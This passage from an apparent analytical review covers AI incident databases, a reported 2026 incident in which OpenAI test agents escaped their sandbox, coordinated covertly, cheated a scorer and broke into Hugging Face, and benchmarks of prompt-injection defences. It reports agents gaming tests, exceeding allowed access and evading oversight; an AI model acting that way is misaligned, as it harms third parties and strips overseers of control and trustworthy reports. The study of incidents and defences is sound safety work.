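One curator made or settled the initial labels for the registry. A second person then reviewed all 487 records with the existing labels visible. This would catch omissions and obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people would choose the same labels independently, so the team reports no measure of agreement.

Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records in which the agent's role is debatable: it may have acted, been the target, or produced text that a person then acted on. Among records in which an agent acted, the realized share is 33% as coded, but it could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are labelled.

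The team's employer sells agent security, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. The team declared this conflict of interest, which could bias both what they collected and how they coded it. Separating demonstrations from real harm works against the employer's interest, since only 184 of the 487 records have a documented consequence. The choice of what to collect is harder for an outsider to check. The team plans a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't yet running when they froze the data.

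### Why the totals differ so widely

Totals in incident databases range from hundreds to thousands. Much of the difference comes from what the maintainers count. The table covers four general databases as Kumar and colleagues describe them, along with their own database.

| Database | What one entry represents | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident involving any kind of AI | Public reports, grouped by incident |
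| AIAAIC Repository | An incident or a controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public sources, which people select by hand |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An incident, or a hazard that could lead to one | News articles, grouped into events |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database with new labels | The AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability involving an agent | 17 kinds of public source |

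The AIAAIC Repository can include a public dispute about an algorithm even if nobody lost anything. The OECD includes hazards as well as harm. The MIT tracker labels incidents that are already in the AI Incident Database, so adding their totals would count the same events twice. The Agent Incident Registry also overlaps with the others, because its team searched incident databases for incidents to include.

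OWASP's agentic project also keeps an incident tracker. The project is organised around ten risks, so a case can be useful for illustrating one of them even if nobody was harmed. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak in this way. If the tracker follows the same practice, its total will include potentially harmful attacks as well as those that harmed someone.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, has the largest total, with a claimed 7,000-plus entries in May 2026. That is over 14 times as many as the Agent Incident Registry, which had four more months to collect entries. The index describes its entries as publicly disclosed security incidents, but its front page does not explain what counts as one incident or how sources are checked.

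The index has a column for CVE numbers, and its severity scale goes down to "Info", which would be an odd grade for an event that harmed somebody. It therefore probably counts many individual vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone exploited them. The maintainers also claim to have matched every entry to four frameworks, including both OWASP lists and ATLAS. With 7,000 entries, that would take at least 28,000 decisions, which suggests a good deal of automation, though the page doesn't explain the method. The index may be useful for finding a particular vulnerability, but its total is not a reliable measure of how often AI systems cause harm.

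Duplicates can inflate a total even when two databases agree on what to include. Without merging duplicates, Kumar and colleagues would have reported 602 records instead of 487, or 24% more, from the same reports.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 could be counted in several ways, all of them accurate. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Agent Incident Registry's rules would probably make this one record. A vulnerability database could have an entry for each previously unknown flaw that the agents exploited, in software from more than one company. Counting the affected organisations would give another total, and counting the agents that took part would give about 700.

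### What the first reports left out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. This first report was prompt and fairly open, and registries never receive a better account of most incidents.

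A curator working only from that post would probably have classed the event as an attack in the wild. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own part in the incident. No human had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the event now looks more like a safety failure. Hugging Face needed to keep intruders out in either case, but the disclosure showed that a test environment at another company also needed fixing.

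OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations much as the registry merges duplicates. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Until then, neither company had a reason to link its records of the event to the other's.

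### Who investigated, and with what access

Three detailed accounts followed. Hugging Face published its postmortem on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 recovered actions by the intruding agents between 9 and 13 July. Investigators found logs that the agents had left in an outside workspace and matched them to Hugging Face's own records. They used openly available AI models to decode most of the agents' disguised material. These logs are good evidence of what happened at Hugging Face, but they couldn't show how OpenAI had set up the test or which warnings its staff had received.

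OpenAI had the widest access, including to the agents' chains of thought and its own security alerts. It also had the most to lose from an unflattering account. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI also decided what went into the published report.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with the raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

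This is far more access than outsiders normally get, but OpenAI set important limits on it. The company chose the dates under investigation, which excluded the early warnings in May and the agents' continued activity inside OpenAI after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the raw chains of thought to thirty.

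The investigators state at the front of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. The report is probably best read as independent analysis of evidence that OpenAI supplied.

The investigators tested how complete that evidence was. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied a larger set based on a simpler search. The team then took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this, Redwood Research and METR estimate that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

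Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. They report that it made errors and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it lied to them, but couldn't rule this out. Several sets of records support the broad sequence of events, but the individual anecdotes about agents' motives deserve more caution.

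METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants them to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, which is broader access than METR had in the Hugging Face incident. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

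### What the Hugging Face postmortems found

OpenAI's technical report contains several missed warnings that nobody outside the company could have known about. The table combines them with the public events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training used an internal software service to exchange messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
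| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network | Staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brought the software service down | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed shared credentials and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know |
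| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the connection and disclosed it |

The decision on 27 June is perhaps the most useful detail in any of the reports. The responders had correctly identified an improvised message board but let the test continue. OpenAI reports that when the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or its significance. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI's shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), leaves the 27 June decision out of its timeline.

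OpenAI identifies four patterns of model behaviour as causes: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting each other's goals. OpenAI also found that it hadn't applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, weren't running during the tests either.

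Impossible tasks seem to have been a major factor in what happened. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The outside investigators also conclude that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. They add that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, so agents had many others to find and work with.

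The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI cites attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, while METR and Redwood Research conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had discovered how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they then worried that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI agrees that this worry kept many agents going, and both accounts agree that it was mistaken. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

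The right fix depends on why the agents broke in. Storing the answers more securely would help against agents trying to steal them, but it wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the answers and wanted to hide how they got them. The outside investigators have the stronger case because they traced individual agents' reasoning as those agents joined the attack, though their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol weakens it a little.

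OpenAI's fixes include stricter isolation of test environments, more control over internet access and continuous security testing. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation that involves tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

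OpenAI is introducing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. Of its fixes, this one best addresses the failure on 27 June. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Smaller companies could copy the 30-minute rule without OpenAI's equipment.

There is less evidence that the technical repairs will work. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that its production setup can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. But the company ran these checks after the incident, and it acknowledges using hindsight to improve how well its monitors spot this kind of behaviour. Catching the same incident again is therefore weak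 evidence that the monitors would catch a different one. The outside investigators couldn't examine the repairs because that was beyond their agreed scope.

The three postmortems still left gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. She also found it much less technical than Hugging Face's account, which is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from the company's systems. Redwood Research and METR partly fill the first gap in their outside report, which explains that the instructions told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. So the agents hadn't simply misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

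### Silence about controls

Few records in the Agent Incident Registry could support this kind of analysis, because the sources for 390 of the 487 contain no information about controls. A reader can't tell whether the company had no safeguard, had one that failed, or had one that limited the damage. The registry marks these fields as unknown, and Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their statistics. They are right to leave them out, because the remaining 97 records are unlikely to be typical.

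Controls that work are especially hard to find in public reports because failed attacks often go unreported. A postmortem can include them. For example, the agents took over one customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that the platform's own isolation held. A short incident record might have listed Modal only as another victim.

The two kinds of record are useful for different decisions. Developers can use the registry to decide which failures to test for, because it covers hundreds of events across many products. The Hugging Face postmortems cover what OpenAI itself calls an outlier, in a test environment with safeguards deliberately switched off, so they can't show what usually goes wrong with an email assistant. But they contain enough detail for someone to criticise a particular repair. The paper's short account of the Replit deletion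 leaves out whether the code freeze was a technical lock or only an instruction to the agent, which a developer trying to prevent another deletion would need to know.

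## Checking an expert ranking against recorded incidents

OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications was the first to combine a vote of practitioners with data on recorded cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by the list's co-lead Kyriakos Lambros and its founder Steve Wilson, explains how the data part worked and compares the experts' ranking with one based on public records. The two rankings agreed only weakly, but Lambros and Wilson (2026) still conclude that the experts' ranking is robust. The weak agreement is believable, but their tests don't support the robustness claim, because they only changed how software sorted the records, which has no bearing on whether the experts were right.

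Lambros and Wilson help to run the list they are testing, and they are fairly open about the test's limits. They call it exploratory, say it has not been peer-reviewed, and have published enough data for others to recalculate some of the error rates.

### What the records are

The study began with 7,714 records, of which 6,639 could be labelled. Of the labelled records, 6,297 came from the public vulnerability databases CVE, GHSA (GitHub's advisory database) and OSV (which covers open-source software). The other 342 came from the AIAAIC Repository, which collects news of harms and controversies involving AI.

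About 95% of the records are vulnerability entries. OWASP advertises the list as drawing on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) calls all 6,639 "real incidents". That is misleading, because a vulnerability entry may not show whether anyone exploited the flaw, as in the GitLab case.

Lambros and Wilson searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords. They acknowledge that this picked up anything mentioning "AI" or "machine learning", whether or not an LLM was involved. The databases also overlap, since one flaw can have both a CVE number and a GitHub advisory, and Lambros and Wilson don't explain whether they merged such duplicates. Duplicates made up almost a fifth of the candidates for the Agent Incident Registry, so leaving them in could substantially inflate the counts.

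### How the records got their labels

The study sorted records into 20 categories. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new candidates, and four were narrower risks that OWASP planned to fold into broader ones. According to Lambros and Wilson, three language models (Qwen3 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately classified each record, either assigning it a single category or marking it as out of scope.

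One reviewer then labelled 1,200 records by hand to create an answer key. For each record, the reviewer first wrote down a label based on the text alone, so that the three models' votes would not influence it. The reviewer then looked at the votes and made a final decision.

The blind labelling doesn't seem to have worked very well. The reviewer's blind label differed from the models' consensus on 75% of records, or about 900, but the final label differed on only 553. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases or more after seeing it. Some of those changes were probably sensible, since a second look can turn up a missed detail. But the answer key uses the final labels, so it isn't independent of the models. With only one reviewer, the study also can't measure how often two people would have agreed. Lambros and Wilson call this the study's central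 limitation.

They used the answer key and another 323 hand checks to estimate precision, the share of labels in a category that are correct. Precision was 93% for prompt injection and for supply chain. It was 31% for hidden context exposure, partly because attackers often extract an application's hidden text to write a better injection, so one record can fit both categories. Precision was lowest for vector and embedding weaknesses, at 13%.

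Some of these estimates rest on one check or none. The study gives 33% precision, with a 90% interval of 3% to 78%, for a category about using fine-tuning (extra training) to undo a model's safety training. It checked only one label in that category, and that label must have been wrong, because the same calculation would have given 67% if it had been right. None of the 323 checks covered the AIAAIC records, so the precision for those records is assumed.

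### The out-of-scope records

Lambros and Wilson make two statements about out-of-scope records that can't both be true of the same labels. They first say that the three models' consensus puts 2,394 of the 6,639 records out of scope. Later they say that "the 2026 classifier" puts no records out of scope and assigns every one to one of the 20 categories, including the roughly 38% of the answer key that belongs in none of them.

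The most likely explanation is that there were two sets of labels. The published data include one file with a label, a confidence score and a rationale for every record, and another with the three models' votes. The study also compares the models' labels with the original ones, which would make little sense if the models had produced both. If this is right, the counts behind the ranking came from a classifier that the study barely describes, and more than a third of the records it counted were irrelevant. The three models' votes would then have served mainly to check the classifier.

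The study's description of its out-of-scope records also conflicts with its source counts. Lambros and Wilson describe these records as real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. But only 342 records came from AIAAIC, the one source that covers harms of that kind. At least 2,052 of the 2,394 out-of-scope records must therefore have come from vulnerability databases, and most are probably ordinary bugs in software that mentions AI.

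### Correcting the counts

When many labels are wrong, the raw counts are unreliable. A simple correction is:

true count ≈ labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier finds. Suppose a classifier gives 100 records a particular label, with 13% precision and 50% recall. Only 13 of those labels are correct, and those 13 are half of all the true cases, so the corrected estimate is 26 cases instead of 100.

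Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version, a statistical model that treats precision and recall as uncertain, draws 16,000 plausible sets of values, and produces a range of possible ranks for each category. Their explanation of the model seems wrong, however. They write that categories with low precision "get large upward corrections" because much of those categories' counts is misclassification noise, but such noise is a reason to lower a count. Their own comparison, a bathroom scale that reads two pounds too heavy, also implies a downward correction.

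Low precision can only lower the estimate. Low recall raises it, and the corrected count exceeds the labelled count only when recall is lower than precision. If recall in the example were 5% instead of 50%, the 13 correct labels would imply 260 true cases. So the study has probably attributed an effect of low recall to low precision. A worse possibility is that the software adjusts in the wrong direction. The study doesn't print the model's equation, so we can't tell from the text which explanation is right.

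Low recall strongly affects the estimates for the AIAAIC records. The study had no direct measurement of recall for 16 of the 20 categories, so it assumed about 1%. It also assumed an average precision of 50%. Under the simple formula, these two assumptions would turn 100 labels into an estimated 5,000 true cases. The study doesn't list which categories had measured recall, so it's hard to tell how much the assumptions raised the estimate for any particular category.

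### Where the vote and the data disagree

Lambros and Wilson compared the rankings using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small differences less than large ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with either no real agreement between the experts and the records or a moderate amount. The comparison covers only 17 categories, and the rank of most of them in the incident records is very uncertain.

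Five categories had the largest disagreements. The table gives each one's rank among the 20, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Category | Experts' rank | Data rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploiting MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
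| Weaponised use of LLMs | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Lambros and Wilson offer an explanation for each of these. They say prompt injection is low in the data because defences work, and that attacks on memory and MCP are too new to have left many records. They also say misinformation is high because it overlaps with other categories, and weaponised use is high because its definition is broad. Any of these explanations could be right, but they came up with all five after seeing the results, and each gives a reason why the experts might still be right.

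The numbers also cast doubt on the explanation for weaponised use. Lambros and Wilson attribute the category's 863 incidents to things like deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. If 863 is the number of labels, as it appears to be, at least 521 of them came from vulnerability databases, which don't record deepfakes. A classifier that had to assign every record to a category may have put many unrelated bugs in this one.

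Misinformation's second place is uncertain for similar reasons. A deepfake video of a politician could count as misinformation, weaponised use or an attack through images and video, and the classifier had to choose one. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that the reviewer also found these cases hard to separate. The result also depends on the AIAAIC records, for which nobody measured precision. The study is therefore poor evidence that misinformation is a bigger problem than the voters thought, although it may well be.

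### How the vote and the data became one list

The vote has 75% of the weight in the final ranking. It came from about 29 respondents, and the study doesn't explain how OWASP chose them. Invicti describes the vote as the judgment of "hundreds of practitioners", and OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing the list. Those people may have helped in ways other than voting.

To combine the two rankings, Lambros and Wilson converted the experts' ranks and the incident rates to a common scale that measures distance from the average. They then added three-quarters of the expert score to one-quarter of the incident score. Suppose a risk is half a unit below average in the expert score and two units above average in the incident score. Its combined score is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 2, or 0.125, which is slightly above average.

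The project leads told readers of the published list that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn practitioners' judgment, according to Help Net Security. That is a reasonable argument for giving the data a small weight, but the study includes no calculation showing that the chosen weight of 25% is better than 10% or 40%.

Three of the ten risks were ranked by the vote alone: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. Almost all of their records came from one type of source, so their incident rates couldn't be cross-checked. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, one of the biggest moves on the list, without any direct contribution from the incident data. The incident rates of these three risks still helped set the common scale for the other risks, so an error in them could shift the others slightly.

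The blend probably uses a higher incident rate for prompt injection than the one that ranked twelfth. When OWASP merges a narrow risk into a broader one, the study adds their incident rates together. OWASP's published prompt injection category includes attacks that cross between text, images and audio, so it presumably absorbed the separate category for those attacks. That separate category had 44% precision, and the original classifier put too many records in it.

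The ten entries are not the experts' ten biggest worries, because the blend could only reorder the ten risks already on the 2025 list. Misinformation stayed on the list despite coming thirteenth in the vote, while persistent memory poisoning came fourth but has no entry of its own. OWASP may have left memory poisoning out because its agentic list already covers it.

The paper presents the final order more cautiously than the published list does. It places prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure joint first, because a simpler way of combining the rankings put disclosure first. Excessive agency, supply chain and data poisoning form a middle group, followed by unbounded consumption. The paper leaves the last four risks unordered because the results don't separate them.

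Misinformation, one of those last four, moved from ninth to seventh, but according to the study, seventh place can't be distinguished from tenth. Help Net Security nonetheless presents the rise as an example of the data changing the list. The only clear move the study identifies is excessive agency joining the middle group.

### Does the ranking hold up?

Lambros and Wilson tested whether other classifiers would produce a different ranking. They fixed the rules in advance and had four language models relabel a set of records. The original classifier scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The four models scored between 0.691 and 0.744. None of their rankings was measurably closer to the answer key than the original classifier's.

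This test examined the ranking based on the data. It couldn't test the expert ranking, which comes from 29 people's survey votes and doesn't change when records are relabelled. It therefore doesn't support Lambros and Wilson's conclusion that the expert ranking is robust because the classifiers "do not move it". The two rankings differ, and if the data ranking is stable, that difference is stable too.

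The test was also less demanding than it sounds. Every model Lambros and Wilson tried scored worse than the original classifier, so they never tested their claim that a stronger classifier can't improve the ranking. They call the four models "frontier", meaning among the most capable available, but three dated from 2024 and the fourth from April 2025, so all were over a year old by August 2026. The reviewer had also seen the votes of three of the four models while making the answer key.

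Even the headline score is hard to interpret. The study puts chance at about 0.5 on its accuracy measure, which fits a yes-or-no task, whereas guessing among 20 categories would score about 0.05. The study probably turned the task into yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't explain this.

The best evidence for the classifier is a separate comparison with the answer key, in which its ranking of categories by count closely matched the reviewer's. The rank correlation was 0.918, where 1 means an identical order. The classifier therefore gets the overall order about right, at least by one person's standards, even though many individual labels are wrong. This is possible because errors in both directions can partly cancel out.

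Agreement between classifiers does not show whether the corpus represents real attacks. If a company never reports a leaked price list, no database will have a record of it, and every classifier will miss it even if they all agree on the recorded incidents. Types of attack that rarely reach a public database will be underrepresented for the same reason.

The study includes one check against outside records. OWASP's agentic project had independently collected 46 incidents, and the study's classification reproduced only 26% of their labels, or about 12. Lambros and Wilson call this "corroboration, not proof". That is generous, because although the result is better than random guessing among 20 categories, about three-quarters of the labels were wrong or at least different. Incidents involving agents may be harder to classify than bug reports, and 46 is a small sample. OWASP also expects much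 of the future damage to involve agents, so a method that performs badly on them is a poor guide to future incidents.

### Why prompt injection ranks so low in the data

Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have fallen out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used only raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks become public. At least two other explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for anyone using the list.

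| Explanation | Why the count would be low | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective defence | Attackers try, but controls stop most of them | Company logs with many attempts and few successes |
| Under-reporting | Attacks succeed, but victims don't notice or don't publish | Private investigations that find many cases missing from public records |
| Database coverage | Attacks become public, but vulnerability databases seldom give them an entry | A much higher rank in collections built from news, court records and researchers' posts |

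The study has no data on attempted attacks, so it can't show that defences are working. Wilson also told ReversingLabs, a security company, that attackers are improving their prompt injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits badly with this explanation. The published list itself advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model. Defences could still be working if companies are good at limiting what a fooled model can do, but someone would need to measure that. Without that measurement, the same argument could support any high expert ranking, whatever the incident count, because a low count could always be attributed to good defences.

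Under-reporting is plausible because a successful attack can be almost invisible, as Dana's leak was at first. OWASP's explanation also relies partly on under-reporting, since it says the public count understates the risk. A company should probably keep its defences if they are making attacks fail, but if it can't see the attacks, it needs better monitoring first.

Database coverage is the explanation with the most support from the study itself. About 95% of the corpus came from vulnerability databases, which mostly list flaws in particular products, whereas the weakness behind prompt injection is common to LLM applications. Such a corpus would probably contain few prompt injections even if attackers used them every day.

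The labelling may have further lowered the count of prompt injections. Each record got only one label, and prompt injection is a method that usually leads to some other result. EchoLeak, for example, could be labelled as either prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. If the classifier and the reviewer both tended to label records by result, correcting for precision and recall would not add the missing prompt injections back to the count.

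Finally, prompt injection may not really rank so low. The 90% interval for its rank runs from 4th to 18th, so the data don't rule out a place near the top. There may therefore be no low rank for OWASP's "defense effect" to explain.

### What incident counts leave out

Even with better labels, a count would treat all incidents as equal. A bug that crashes a hobbyist's chatbot and a flaw that exposes a million medical files each count as one record. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know how severe each type of failure is as well as how often it happens, but the data half of OWASP's ranking has no measure of severity.

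A count also depends on how widely companies use each kind of system. Suppose that 10,000 companies run chatbots and 100 run agents with access to their payments. If the chatbots have 50 recorded failures and the agents have five, the chatbots have ten times as many failures, but their failure rate is 0.5%, compared with 5% for the agents. OWASP's data don't include usage figures, so the counts can't be converted into rates.

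A category's rank also depends on how broadly it is defined. If OWASP split sensitive information disclosure into leaks of passwords, personal data and trade secrets, each part would have fewer records and would probably rank lower, although the risk would be the same. Merging small risks into large ones has the opposite effect. Whoever defines the categories therefore has some control over the ranking, even without changing the data.

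The study's two rankings agree most on sensitive information disclosure, which is near the top of both. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that the clearest agreement is on excessive agency, but Lambros and Wilson don't include it in their own list of agreements. A team with time for only one control could reasonably choose one against leaks, since that choice doesn't depend much on whether the voters or the databases are right.

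Outsiders will find it difficult to improve on the study using the same records. The answer key is public, so a second reviewer could relabel the 1,200 records, which would be well worth doing. But the published records use internal numbers instead of the original CVE or AIAAIC identifiers, so readers can't easily look up a case to check whether anyone was harmed. A better test might start with the 184 cases in the Agent Incident Registry in which harm occurred, although that collection is much smaller and has its own publication bias.

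## Tests of defences and security tools

Incident counts can help a developer decide which attacks to worry about, but choosing a defence requires tests that run the same attacks against the same system with and without it. Researchers have published many such tests since 2025. The results vary so much with the model, the benchmark and the testers that a success rate means little without those details.

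### What a useful record contains

If a vendor tells Dana's employer that its filter blocks 99% of prompt injections, the employer would need to know several other things before buying the filter.

| Item | What Dana's employer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Could the test attacker only send emails, or also change the assistant's files and tools? |
| System and version | Which model and tools did the testers use? |
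| Attack success without the defence | How many of the attacks would have failed anyway? |
| Attack success with the defence | How many still worked? |
| Loss of useful function | How many ordinary requests does the assistant now get wrong? |
| Cost | How much slower and more expensive is each request? |
| Adaptation | Did the testers change their attacks to suit this filter? |

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a Slack chat workspace and a travel service. Testers run each of its 97 ordinary tasks first without an attack, then with a malicious instruction in something the agent reads. Software checks the final state of the simulation, such as whether money has left the account, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says it did.

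The number of attack cases in AgentDojo depends on the version. Kumar and colleagues count 629, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used 949 in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Eight extra attacker goals, each paired with all 40 office tasks, would account for the 320 additional cases.

The attack success rate without a defence is easy to overlook, but it is needed to interpret the rate with one. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their 949 attacks on five undefended models, and 36.1% worked against GPT-4.1 but only 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Flash Lite also completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it was probably often too weak to do what the attacker wanted. No attack worked against GPT-5.5, so the success rate on that model would have been 0% even with a filter that did nothing.

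### What the catalogues record about defences

An ATLAS mitigation has an identifier, a description and links to the techniques it should counter. For example, AML.M0000 advises organisations to limit the technical details they publish about their machine learning. *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a copy of these entries from CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, labels one of this mitigation's links "almost-certain". The label presumably indicates confidence in the link rather than a measured chance of stopping an attack.

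OWASP publishes two quarterly guides to security products. *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) matches products to the risks on OWASP's LLM list, and *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) matches them to threats to agents. Both sort open-source and commercial products by stage of development. A buyer can use them to find products that claim to address prompt injection, but two products with the same claimed coverage could differ tenfold in how many attacks they stop. The project has sponsors that sell AI security products, and OWASP lists former sponsors that larger security companies have bought.

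The *LLM Security Database* from Promptfoo, which makes a scanner for LLM applications, summarises 985 research findings and lists the models each paper tested. A person reviews every summary before publication, but the measurements are the researchers' own unless an entry mentions independent verification, so the database is best used as an index to papers.

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) built a smaller database because ATLAS didn't specify which model versions an attack worked on. Each of their 44 records has 12 fields, including the model version, the tools available to the model and the attack's reported success rate. None of the fields covers a defence.

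Gandhi and colleagues use these records to draw attack graphs, which are maps of the steps an attacker could take through a system. In their example rules, an agent is open to prompt injection only if it lacks input sanitisation. Adding any filter would therefore remove that step from the map, whether the filter stops a tenth of attacks or nearly all of them.

### Filters, permissions and approval

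A filter checks text on its way into or out of an agent. The simplest kind, a detector, classifies text as hostile or harmless and blocks what it considers hostile. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a different design with two filters, each of them a language model. If Dana asks her assistant to summarise an email, the process goes like this:

1. The assistant fetches the email.
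2. A "Sanitizer" receives Dana's request and the email, and rewrites the email without anything that looks like an injected instruction.
3. The assistant reads the rewritten email and decides what to do.
4. If the assistant wants to use a tool, a "Minimizer" first removes any information that Dana's request doesn't require.

The table gives their AgentDojo results for the model GPT-4o.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
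|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| Marking untrusted text as untrusted | 71.7% | 41.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58.4% | 0.0% |

The detector stops most attacks but also halves the agent's useful function. On another benchmark, τ-bench, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its ordinary tasks, down from 51.7%.

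How much the detector lowers the AgentDojo score is harder to determine. *The Price of Safety* (2026) also gives 41.5% for GPT-4o with the detector, but puts the undefended score at 69.0%, which makes the loss 27.5 percentage points instead of 41.5. Bhagwatkar and colleagues may have rerun the undefended agent and compared it with an older detector result.

Adding the Minimizer reduces the number of tasks the agent completes and doesn't improve security in these tests, because the Sanitizer alone already stops every attack. The attacks were too weak to show whether the Minimizer helps when something gets past the Sanitizer.

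Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs. In the tool restriction test, the model chose its tools before reading any untrusted text, and the system disabled the rest. Developers can also replace a powerful tool with a narrower one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a standard file search command that can also run programs. A developer could replace it with a tool that only searches.

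Restricting an agent's tools doesn't help much when the attacker needs the same tool as the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it leak data in a plausible message. Dana's assistant needs to send email, so her employer would have to restrict the recipients or contents of its emails.

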